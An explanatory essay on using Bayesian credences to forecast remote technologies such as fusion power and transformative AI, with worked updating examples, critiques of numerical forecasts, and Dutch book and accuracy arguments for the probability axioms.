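# Bayesian updating in long-term technology forecasting, and whether it can coherently be rejected

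## The basic ideas behind a probability forecast

Long-term technology forecasting tries to predict when, if ever, a technology that does not yet exist will arrive. Typical subjects are commercial fusion power, a crewed landing on Mars, and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Many forecasters assign probabilities to the possible dates rather than naming a single year, and use Bayes' rule, from probability theory, to revise those probabilities as news comes in. Other people think this exercise is nearly meaningless for questions this remote, because nobody can check the numbers.

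Disputes about probability forecasts usually start over a single number. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 35% chance that a fusion plant will be supplying a public electricity grid by 2035, and a listener replies that she made the number up. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introductory essay for sceptics, opens with almost the same exchange about a forecast of 20%, and the blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* has it about a landing on Mars before 2050. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can draw a hundred balls and count. Nobody can check a 45% chance of a Mars landing that way. A forecaster who gave the chance as 45.11782% would sound like a crank, and the sceptic wants to know why 45% is any better.

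### What the number is about

Part of the trouble is that "probability" has more than one established meaning. On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of times that something happens in a series of similar events. This suits urns and insurance tables but has an awkward consequence for one-time events. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the proportion of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin was. Richard von Mises, who built the most thorough version of the frequency theory, accepted this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes him as writing that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard the listener is right about the fusion plant, because 2035 will happen only once and there is no series in which to count.

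On the degree-of-belief reading, the 35% describes the forecaster. It is her credence, the strength of her belief in a claim as a number from 0 to 1. One traditional way to give this content is through betting: a credence of 0.35 means that she regards $35 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the plant is running by 2035. (People who hate gambling may refuse the ticket at any price, so the link between belief and betting is looser than it looks.)

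The two readings are compatible. Someone who knows what is in the urn will normally have a credence of 0.4 in white because the proportion of white balls is 0.4. The choice between readings matters when there is no proportion to go by, as in most long-term technology forecasts.

A credence also doesn't show how much the person holding it knows. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin, a coin with a bias in some unknown direction, and a process about which one knows nothing except that somebody has labelled its two outcomes "heads" and "tails". The right credence in heads is 50% for all three. The post argues that this is fine because anyone who wants to know the evidence behind a number can ask. It grants that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, and those more lightly than a weather forecast. *Understanding Subjective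 Probabilities* suggests that how lightly someone holds a probability could be defined as how far it would be likely to move after the next few pieces of information.

Reading the 35% as a degree of belief answers the complaint that it refers to nothing, but does much less to answer the complaint that it is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lays out the standard rules. Credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, the credence in a claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true, and credences must change in a certain way when evidence arrives. A forecaster at 5% can satisfy these rules as well as one at 35%. Subjective Bayesians accept that and allow any starting point that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians add a further requirement, typically some even-handedness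 between possibilities that the evidence does not separate. A listener who says "you made it up" might be objecting only to the freedom to choose a starting point, or might be rejecting something much larger, and the two objections need quite different replies.

### From one number to a spread of dates

A claim about 2035 is one point on a distribution over dates, which assigns probability to every possible arrival date, including "never". In AI, a person's "timelines" are their distribution over dates for when AI will reach some stated level.

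Suppose the fusion forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance by 2029, 35% by 2035, 50% by 2042, and 90% by 2110, with the remaining 10% shared between later dates and never. Her median is 2042, the date by which she gives arrival a 50% chance. Her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2110, the dates by which she gives it a 10% and a 90% chance.

Both figures are easy to misread. On these numbers, she gives the plant only about a 2% chance of opening in 2042 itself, so the median is not a prediction of that year. The interval extends 13 years before the median and 68 years after it, because the plant cannot open in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. If she raised her probability that the plant never opens to 15%, the interval would have no upper end, because her probability that it had opened would not reach 90% by any date.

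### One update, worked through

Where might the 35% come from? Here is a toy version. The forecaster considers two hypotheses. Under "fast", the remaining engineering problems give way to money and effort within a few years. Under "slow", at least one of them takes decades. She gives each a credence of 0.5. If fast is true, she thinks arrival by 2035 has a probability of 60%; if slow is true, 10%. Her forecast is the average of the two, with her credences as the weights:

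0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35

This is the law of total probability. To find the probability of a claim, one splits it into cases, multiplies the claim's probability in each case by the probability of that case, and adds the results (*Formal Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

Now a pilot plant is about to attempt its target output. The forecaster thinks success has probability 0.6 if fast is true and 0.2 if slow is true. (This 0.6 has nothing to do with the 60% above; the two figures just happen to match.) Before the attempt, then, she spreads her credence over four possibilities:

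| | Pilot succeeds | Pilot fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The pilot succeeds. Under conditionalization, her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in that claim given the evidence. She first sets to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, which here is the whole "fails" column. The remaining probabilities, 0.30 for fast and 0.10 for slow, sum to 0.40, so she divides each by 0.40 to make them sum to 1. This gives 0.75 for fast and 0.25 for slow. Fast is still three times as probable as slow, as it was within the "succeeds" column before the attempt, because conditionalization preserves the ratios between possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

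The 0.5 she started with is her prior, and the 0.75 she ended with is her posterior. She got from one to the other using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The calculation is quicker with odds. Prior odds of 1 to 1, multiplied by 3, give posterior odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

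The forecast for 2035 follows by the same averaging as before:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475

So it rises from 35% to 47.5%. Had the pilot failed, fast would have dropped to one third and the forecast to about 27%.

She chose five numbers by judgement: the prior, the two chances of arrival, and the two chances of a successful pilot. She also chose to consider only these two hypotheses. The rest was arithmetic. The forecast depends heavily on these judgements. A colleague who gives fast a prior of only 20%, but agrees with her about everything else, starts with a forecast of 20% and ends at about 31%. Another colleague shares her 50% prior but thinks the pilot would have had a 0.5 chance of success even if slow were true, so the same success raises his forecast from 35% to just 37%. Bayes' rule can't settle which of the three is right, but it does show where they disagree. The first colleague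 disagrees with her about the prior and the second about the likelihoods, and those disagreements call for different arguments.

The figure of 47.5% assumes that the pilot's result affects her forecast only as evidence of whether fast or slow is true. If a success would also bring in investors who speed up construction, the 60% and the 10% should change too, and 47.5% is too low.

The axioms of probability constrain her credences at a single time. Together with her five numbers and the assumption about the pilot, they set her probability, before the attempt, of arrival *given* a success at 47.5%. The claim that she should adopt 47.5% once the success has happened requires a further norm, about how beliefs at one time should relate to beliefs at another. Some critics of Bayesian forecasting object to this step. Most Bayesians accept both norms, but each needs its own defence.

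### Bayesian epistemology and Bayesian statistics

The norms in that example belong to Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how strongly people ought to believe things. Bayesian statistics is a body of methods for drawing conclusions from data. The two use the same mathematics, and people in this dispute often conflate them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* gives a simple statistical example. A student claims a talent for tasting tea. One hypothesis is that she is guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right about each cup, and the other is that she has some skill, with a 3/4 chance. The prior for skill is 1/3. She gets all five cups right, which raises the credence in skill to 243/307, or about four fifths. The calculation has the same form as the one for the pilot plant, but here each hypothesis states a definite chance of success per cup, so the likelihoods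 follow by multiplication. If five cups aren't enough, the experimenter can also pour fifty more. The fusion forecaster had to judge her likelihoods directly, and she has only one pilot plant. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* says that "we guess" in such cases, relying on experience and rough models of the world, because nobody can calculate the exact weight of most real evidence.

For that reason, the success of Bayesian statistics is weak support for the 35%. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), writing as practising statisticians, go further in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They argue that the most successful Bayesian work in statistics does not support the philosophy that identifies Bayesian inference with rationality. Much of that success, they say, comes from checking a model against data and revising it when it fits badly, which Bayesian confirmation theory does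 not cover. In the fusion example, that would mean noticing that neither fast nor slow describes what is going on, which a forecaster cannot discover by shifting credence between the two. Using Bayesian methods in statistics is also separate from having credences, so a person can dislike priors in a clinical trial and still have credences about fusion.

### Why long-term technology questions are hard to test

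The arithmetic above does not depend on anyone checking the answer. Some subjects allow far more checking than others.

Forecasts are well *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often such events happen. This is easy to check for weather, because a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day learns within a day whether it rained. After a few years she has a long list of days on which she said 20%. If it rained on about a fifth of them, and her other percentages match in the same way, her forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasters in other fields have borrowed this check. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies a reliability score from meteorology to a crowd's predictions about disease.

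Election forecasts are harder to test. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on the morning of the election, four well-known forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 72%, 91%, 98% and 99%. She lost. The first forecaster had given that result a probability of 28% and the last 1%, so it favours the first over the last by a likelihood ratio of 28. But it can't show that 72% was a good forecast, because a forecast of 40% would have done better still.

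Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that presidential elections are rare and so yield little evidence of any forecaster's skill, according to the part of their abstract reproduced in the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that various statistical methods allow a verdict much sooner. One way to get more data is to pool forecasts. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) checks its model's calibration on presidential forecasts from July through November of the election years 2012 to 2020. This gives many forecasts, but they come from only three elections, and forecasts of the same election tend to be right or wrong together.

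Both sides of that argument know the date of the next election, agree that past elections are the relevant comparison, and will accept the declared winner. A technology forecast often has no fixed date, no agreed set of past cases to compare with, and no agreed way to decide the outcome.

A long-term technology forecast concerns an event, such as the first arrival of fusion power, that can't be repeated to test the forecast. The answer also comes late. A "yes" on the 2035 question could come in any year before then, but a "no" can't come until 2035 is over, so forecasts that came true will be overrepresented in any early tally. The forecaster also put a 10% probability on arrival after 2110, and she will never learn how that part of her forecast turned out.

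A forecaster also has to choose which past cases to use for comparison. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises even for ordinary events. *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Records of human lifespans at least show which groupings predict well. For fusion, one person will point to energy technologies that had already worked in a laboratory, another to technologies whose backers had been promising them for decades, and the two base rates will be far apart. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and concedes that there is often no useful class for the impact of a new technology.

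Finally, the question may be vague. The funder Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a forecast from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on what counts as wide access, because the date falls in a different decade for thousands of users than for millions or billions.

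Some technology questions have fewer of these difficulties than others. A crewed landing on Mars before 2050 will happen once at most and may take until 2050 to settle, but hardly anyone will dispute whether it has occurred. The arrival of transformative AI has all four difficulties, unless the forecaster first replaces it with a narrower event that people could recognise.

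## What a person who rejects Bayesian reasoning may be rejecting

Someone who says "I'm not a Bayesian about AI timelines" may only dislike seeing percentages in print, or may think that degrees of belief have nothing to do with knowledge. Very few arguments work against both positions, so it helps to find out which one the person holds.

### Five claims, and who drops which

In October 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo broke Bayesian epistemology into five claims about how people should ideally reason:

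1. They reason in terms of propositions, each of which is either true or false.
2. They give each proposition a credence.
3. The credence is subjective: it expresses a person's degree of belief.
4. At any one time, their credences obey the axioms of probability.
5. When evidence arrives, they revise their credences by Bayes' rule.

Traditional epistemologists accept the first claim and drop the second. They ask whether a person knows something, and many analyse knowledge as a kind of justified true belief, which a person either has or lacks. But people who talk of plain belief can also accept credences. Schwarz's *Are credences beliefs about probability?* describes a continuing dispute in which some philosophers reduce plain belief to credence, some reduce credence to plain belief, and others think that both exist and neither reduces to the other.

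Frequentists reject the third claim because they take a probability to be a proportion in a series of events, not anyone's degree of belief.

The fourth claim requires two logically equivalent statements to get the same credence even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent, and no human or computer can check every such case. Garrabrant induction, a mathematical theory of reasoning with limited computing time, therefore allows credences to break the axioms along the way, as long as they come to obey them in the limit.

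Radical probabilists keep the probability axioms but drop Bayes' rule. A forecaster who rereads her argument may spot a consequence she had missed and lower her credence, although she has observed nothing new. Radical probabilists let her move to any credences that obey the axioms, provided that each credence eventually settles. If a credence oscillated forever, a bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against her, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together would lose her money whatever happened.

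Ngo gives up the first claim because he thinks people reason better with whole models that are more or less true. He still accepts Bayesianism in the special case where the reasoner already has every relevant hypothesis and only one of them is exactly true.

### One question, six refusals

All five claims concern ideal reasoning, but many people who reject a forecast do so for more practical reasons. Suppose a ministry asks an adviser whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. It is considering a small, inexpensive unit to monitor AI and plan for disruption, and a law restricting the release of powerful AI models, which would cost some companies a great deal. A conventional Bayesian adviser might say 35%, then work out how each proposal would turn out if the technology arrived by then and if it didn't, and weight the results by those probabilities. The table gives six ways of refusing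 to do this, starting with the one that gives up least of the Bayesian approach. The figures are invented.

| Refusal | Claims dropped | Answer about 2040 | Advice to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to publish a number | None | "I have a figure, but I won't circulate it." | Weighs both proposals using her private figure |
| Bars the number from public policy | None | "Any figure I gave you couldn't justify a law." | Set up the unit, which is useful on any estimate; don't base the law on a forecast |
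| Doubts that explicit numbers help | None, as ideals | "First tell me how it would come about." | Set up the unit and have it study that; hold the law back until someone has a good model |
| Gives a range | A single credence per claim | "Between 15% and 60%." | Set up the unit; no verdict if the law is worth its cost only above 40% |
| Revises by another rule | Bayes' rule | "35%. It was 45% before I thought it through again." | Weighs both proposals at 35% |
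| Has no credences | Credences, and with them the rules for credences | "No number, but I can tell you what is wrong with the arguments." | Choose whatever best survives criticism, and correct it if it goes wrong |

The advisers are ordered by how much of Bayesianism each gives up, which is different from how much each will tell the ministry. For example, the adviser who revises by another rule will still give anyone a figure.

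Even a committed Bayesian can have good reasons not to state her probabilities publicly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want such figures kept out of public policy because nobody can justify the figures to the people those policies would burden. They don't mind academics or companies using them. Their main target is the probability of human extinction, but they also discuss a question on the website Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but dismissed it as a guide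 to policy. They write that if they had believed the forecast for parity in a fuller sense, they would have wanted the safe transition to such AI to be a global priority. Their objection is to the forecasts now available, and it doesn't contradict any of Ngo's five claims.

### Do explicit numbers help people think?

A person who rejects Bayesian reasoning may be doubting the use of explicit numbers. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky describes the habit of making decisions by writing down probabilities and values. For example, he considers whether to buy travel insurance for $10. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he will use it to get a $500 fare refunded, so it is worth $5 and he shouldn't buy it. For harder questions, he asks himself at what prices he would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. If the event is that fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030,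 he would never pay $80 for the ticket and would never sell it for $20. His credence is therefore between 20% and 80%, and he considers 50% a reasonable starting point before any analysis.

The habit of writing down probabilities is motivated by a family of theorems. Roughly, they show that people who don't act as if they were maximising expected value make choices that are inconsistent, self-defeating or odd in some other way. But the theorems don't require anyone to write probabilities down, just as most people, Karnofsky points out, eat a fairly steady number of calories without counting them. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the habit but admits that there is "a large gulf" between the theorems and the practice, and that the practice has a thin track record. He also warns about what he calls modesty probabilities, where people give a 1% or 10% chance to something they find almost impossible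 because they don't know how to be confident in a lower number.

In a 2023 reply to Karnofsky, a critic compares two poker players. One knows the rules and the deck, and gains by calculating what her opponent probably holds. The other has never heard of a card game. He could assign probabilities to his confused guesses about what is happening, but he would do better to ask what everyone is playing. The critic thinks AI forecasters may be more like the second player. He is happy to use near-term forecasts of wars, because the causes of past wars recur and some forecasters have a record of tracking them. But he wants an account of how AI would develop before he takes a probability distribution over dates seriously.

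The usual defence is that people have to decide anyway, and that writing down probabilities helps them make vague thinking more precise. The critic accepts this for people who already have roughly the right considerations in mind. The two sides mainly disagree about whether forecasters of transformative AI do, and neither can settle that by citing the theorems.

Ngo's earlier post, *Against strong bayesianism*, attacks the theoretical ideal itself. It argues against the view that Bayesian inference is the single correct way to reason and that all good reasoning approximates it. Ngo does not attack the weaker view that Bayesian methods are often the right tool in statistics. He asks readers to imagine a machine that is only a gigantic lookup table listing the best action for every sequence of inputs in the next million years. It would behave perfectly without ever thinking, so nobody should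 study it to learn about thinking. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian, who has to keep track of every way the universe could be, is just as poor a model.

Ngo then invents a literal-minded woman called Alice who tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider the hypothesis that a demon is deceiving her, work out her credences to as many digits as possible, or stop testing her ideas by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by predicting in advance. Each time, her friend Bob tells her not to be silly and appeals to common sense. Ngo keeps much of what Bob likes, including degrees of belief, base rates, frequent updating and scoring rules for grading forecasts, but he wants to judge each on its own merits.

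One reader answered by comparing Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Writing its equations on a car won't improve the car, but a good engine designer still knows them. The comparison has some merit, since the Bayesian layout helped the fusion forecaster and her two colleagues find where they disagreed. But all three had already agreed that "fast" and "slow" were the hypotheses to consider, while the card player who doesn't know the game doesn't yet know which hypotheses to consider.

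### When "I have no idea" is a forecast

Many people asked about transformative AI say that they have no idea when it will arrive. Some of them are rejecting Bayesian forecasting altogether, but a few more questions often produce a forecast. The adviser might say that she would be very surprised if it arrived next month, that she wouldn't bet her house against its arriving by 2100, and that she isn't sure it will ever arrive. She might give it a 5% chance by 2030, 30% by 2040, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, with the other 30% on later dates and never. Someone with those credences can accept all five of Ngo's claims. Her distribution is very wide, but it still bears on the ministry's decision, since a 30% chance by 2040 is more than enough to justify a cheap monitoring unit.

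However, having no idea can't mean giving every date 50%. Suppose she applies Karnofsky's ticket to 2040, finds that she would neither pay $80 nor sell for $20, and settles on the midpoint. If she reacts the same way to a 2060 ticket, she gets 50% again. Together, the two answers leave no probability for the twenty years in between, which is a precise opinion and so conflicts with having no idea. She could avoid this by choosing a higher number for 2060, or by declining to pick any number between $20 and $80, which would mean giving a range.

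### Doing without credences

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, podcast co-hosts with research backgrounds in machine learning, go much further. They object to credences as an account of knowledge, though not to Bayesian methods in statistics. In this they follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and that it doesn't matter how strongly anyone believes an explanation.

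In the debate *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, Liron Shapira asked Chugg and Masrani for the probability that AI will bring disaster. Chugg declined because any number he gave would vary wildly from day to day and he wouldn't be willing to bet on it. Masrani wouldn't say whether the chance of humanity collapsing within a century was above one in a million. But he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He also called humanity's prospects solid, and agreed that he wouldn't have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. So he has beliefs of varying strength and changes them in response to events, but he refuses to give numbers because he thinks they encourage people to compare things they shouldn't.

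Masrani's objection is clearest in his reply to Toby Ord, a philosopher who started from expert opinion and estimated a chance of about one in two that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani argues that another expert could announce 0.00001% on the same basis, and nobody would have learned anything. This is a fair complaint about numbers offered in place of arguments. It has less force against a forecaster who sets out her hypotheses and likelihoods, because critics can dispute each of them.

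### Three tests for a refusal

A person can reject some of Ngo's five claims and still hold a position that is coherent in the ordinary sense. To count as coherent, the position should pass three tests.

A person who rejects Bayesian reasoning fails the sure-loss test if they would accept a set of bets that together must lose money. Suppose an adviser values a ticket that pays $100 if a technology arrives by 2040 at $35, and a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by 2050 at $30. A trader sells her the first and buys the second from her, which leaves her $5 down. If the technology arrives by 2040, both tickets pay and cancel out. If it arrives in the following decade, she owes another $100, and if it arrives later or never, neither ticket pays. Her mistake is being more confident in a claim than in something that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility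 Arguments for Probabilism* illustrates this mistake with a person who is more confident of rolling a six than of rolling an even number. An adviser who turns down every bet passes the test whatever her beliefs are.

The evidence test is harder to pass by keeping quiet. In 1919 astronomers observed an effect that Einstein had predicted, to the surprise of most physicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that the more surprising a successful prediction is, the more it should raise confidence in the theory. Suppose that AI systems ran a large company for a year without human help. An adviser who says "nobody can know" and makes the same recommendations both before and after that year fails the test. Popper denied that successful predictions make a theory more probable, so his followers have to pass by dropping ideas that events have refuted, which here would include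 "no AI could run a company".

To pass the action test, a person who refuses to assign probabilities must be able to make decisions without implicitly relying on them. Critics of Masrani and Chugg press this test hardest. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani's correspondent argues that credences always influence decisions, even whether to pack an umbrella, so people may as well try to improve them. A commenter on Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* complains that people reject numbers and then act as if their unquantified hunches were good enough. Chugg answers that once people admit ignorance, they no longer look for the best decision, but expect every decision to go partly wrong and prepare to correct it.

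The critics' charge is weaker than they suggest. If the ministry sets up the monitoring unit, an observer can explain the decision by either a 5% chance of something enormous or a 60% chance of something moderate, so the decision doesn't reveal a hidden credence. A better way to apply the test is to ask what would change the refuser's mind. Suppose an adviser opposes the law as premature because the date is unknowable. If she would drop her opposition only if she came to think early arrival was likely, she has been relying on a low probability of it.

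Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of this problem. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and a reader asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They can avoid the problem if they argue that restrictions would do harm whatever the level of risk, but not if their argument needs the risk to be small. Masrani's position is less clear. He has written that spending time and money on the risks of unaligned AI is the decision that best withstands criticism, but in the debate with Shapira he dismissed worries about superintelligence as science fiction. If he means that the arguments for those worries fail, he can say so without assigning a credence. If he means it as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, he is using "science fiction" much as other people use a very low probability.

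## Arguments that beliefs must follow the rules of probability

An adviser loses money whatever happens when she buys a ticket that pays out if a technology arrives by 2040 and sells, for less, a ticket that pays the same amount if it arrives by 2050. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with her beliefs. Philosophers have tried to build on that reaction to prove that credences must obey the axioms of probability. To avoid relying on money, some judged credences by their distance from the truth, or derived the axioms from a few conditions on any measure of belief. Related arguments aim to show that people must revise their credences by conditionalization.

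### Losing money for certain

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 0.3 chance of arriving by the end of 2035, a 0.3 chance of arriving between 2036 and 2050, and a 0.5 chance of arriving by the end of 2050. The two shorter periods make up the longer one, so by the axioms of probability her credence in the longer period should be 0.6. A bookmaker who notices this sells her a ticket on each shorter period for $30 and buys a ticket on the longer period from her for $50. Each ticket pays $100 if the technology arrives in the period it covers.

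| | Arrives by 2035 | Arrives 2036–2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the tickets she buys | −$60 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Price of the ticket she sells | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Winnings on the tickets she bought | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Payment on the ticket she sold | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The bookmaker needed to know only her three credences, and nothing about the technology. Her loss doesn't show which of the three is wrong, because she could avoid the loss by raising the 0.5 or lowering either of the others. A colleague with credences of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 is as safe from the bookmaker as one with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

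The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this kind of trap in passing in 1926. Bruno de Finetti, who identified credences with betting prices, called credences "incoherent" if they leave a person open to it. The argument that everyone's credences should obey the axioms has four premises:

1. A person with a credence of *p* in a claim regards $100 × *p* as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price.
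2. If she regards each of several bets as fair, she regards them as fair together.
3. If her credences break the axioms, some set of bets at her own prices loses her money however things turn out.
4. It is irrational to be open to such a loss.

The claim about a guaranteed loss is a mathematical theorem, and its proof shows which bets the bookmaker can use when a forecaster's credences break each axiom. For example, if she gives only 0.9 to "it will arrive by 2050 or it won't", he can buy from her for $90 a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true. The statement must be true, so she loses $10. This theorem leaves open whether obeying the axioms would protect her. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that it would, against any finite set of bets she considers fair.

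There is still some doubt about what "however things turn out" covers. Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, uses the example of George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair. There is no possible world in which Orwell existed and wasn't Blair. A reader who doesn't know this, and is only 50% sure that they were the same man, will accept a bet that loses in every possible world, although her reasoning is sound. If the phrase covers only the possibilities that her own information leaves open, she is not certain to lose. Mahtani describes several such readings, each with its own version of the axioms, and concludes that the theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality. That conclusion seems too strong for credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, because anyone who understands the dates can foresee the loss.

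Most critics attack the link between credences and bets. People can refuse to bet, and Ramsey noted their "reluctance to bother with trifles". Some defenders imagine a person who must post prices and let an opponent choose which side to take. She would be foolish to post incoherent prices against someone trying to win. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, it doesn't follow that she would be foolish to have incoherent credences. Suppose she knows that a mathematical claim is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which. Her confidence may reasonably be 0.5, even though she might do better to guess and post a price of 0 or 1.

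Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, asks how closely credences are linked to betting. If a credence of 0.3 guaranteed a willingness to bet at that price, a sure loss would count against the credence. But credences are also tied to hopes, fears and plans, so a person can have a credence and still not bet on it. If a credence only makes the bet very likely, the loss may almost never happen. Pettigrew imagines 1,000 credences that break the axioms, each with an independent 99% chance of leading to the expected bet. The bookmaker needs all 1,000 bets to guarantee a loss, and the chance of getting them is about 1 in 23,000. The link might instead be that a person *ought* to bet in line with her credences. In that case the argument is self-defeating, because if it succeeds, she ought to repair her credences before she bets on them.

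Adding bets together has a simpler problem. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both. Defenders usually reply by measuring stakes in units of value instead of dollars, which assumes that those values can be added together.

Critics also ask why a mere possibility of loss should matter so much. If the bookmaker took the other side of every bet in the table, the forecaster would be certain to gain $10. The philosopher Alan Hájek called this a "Czech book" and pointed out that it seems to support breaking the axioms as well as the sure loss supports following them. His solution is to let people accept any bet they regard as fair or better than fair. A coherent person will then also accept a sure gain if someone offers it, but only an incoherent person will accept a sure loss.

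Many defenders no longer rely on betting losses and instead use another remark from Ramsey's essay. He wrote that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone presented the options, which would be absurd. The forecaster does this when she values her two short-period tickets at $60 together but the single long-period ticket at $50, since the pair pays $100 in exactly the same cases as the single ticket. Having two prices for the same thing is a fault even if nobody ever bets against her.

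Even this version of the argument, which is the best one, assumes that a person's credences guide how she values her options in the standard way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that, if they do, incoherence is a defect in how she evaluates those options, but not that every incoherent person is irrational overall. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is less than certain of it, violates the probability axioms without being foolish.

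A forecaster who is sure that a technology will arrive, but has no idea when, may want to give every future year the same credence. If that credence is above zero, the total over enough years will exceed 1. If it is zero, she should be willing to give away, for each year, a ticket that pays $100 if the technology arrives that year, and she is then certain to lose $100. De Finetti thought that zero credences were permissible here. He rejected countable additivity, the principle that extends the addition rule to infinite lists of possibilities, and nobody could actually place the infinitely many bets needed to guarantee her loss. A forecaster who accepts the principle has to give some years more credence than others, even if she feels she has no basis for doing so.

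### Being further from the truth than necessary

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce argued for the axioms by appealing to accuracy instead of bets. If a technology arrives, a credence of 0.9 that it would arrive was more accurate than a credence of 0.6. One popular measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score means greater accuracy.

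Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that a technology will arrive by 2050, and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't.

| | 0.6 in each claim | 0.5 in each claim |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives by 2050 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| It doesn't | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

Whatever happens, she would be more accurate with a credence of 0.5 in each claim. Philosophers say that the 0.5s *accuracy-dominate* the 0.6s. The forecaster with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 has the same problem, although changing her credences to 4/15, 4/15 and 8/15 would reduce her penalty by only 1/300 in every case.

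The general theorem appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). If the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, every set of credences that breaks the axioms is dominated by a set that obeys them, and no set that obeys them is dominated by any other set of credences in the same claims. The argument that people should obey the axioms adds the premise that it is irrational to hold dominated credences when undominated ones are available.

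A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone whose credences obey the axioms expects those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a person with a credence of 0.35 expects the lowest penalty from keeping it. If the penalty were the unsquared distance from the truth, she would expect the lowest penalty from moving to 0. Unsquared distance also gives 0.6/0.6 and 0.5/0.5 the same total penalty of 1.0, so 0.5/0.5 no longer dominates 0.6/0.6 as it does in the table.

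Because so much depends on the choice of measure, Joyce needed a reason to insist on strictly proper ones. He argued that for any credences that obey the axioms, some possible evidence makes them the only rational response. Knowing the mix of balls in an urn is an example. He reasoned that if the measure were not strictly proper, someone with such evidence might judge other credences to be just as good, and so be permitted to abandon the only rational ones. Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it.

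Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that the rule against dominated credences can conflict with the evidence. They imagine a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads, and someone whose credence is 0.7 in heads, which fits the evidence, but 0.6 in tails. Changing the 0.6 to 0.3 would make her credences add up to 1, but if the coin lands tails, her Brier penalty would rise from 0.65 to 0.98. Any credences certain to beat hers would require changing the 0.7, for which she had good evidence. One can reply that a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence about tails, but that comes close to assuming the axioms of probability.

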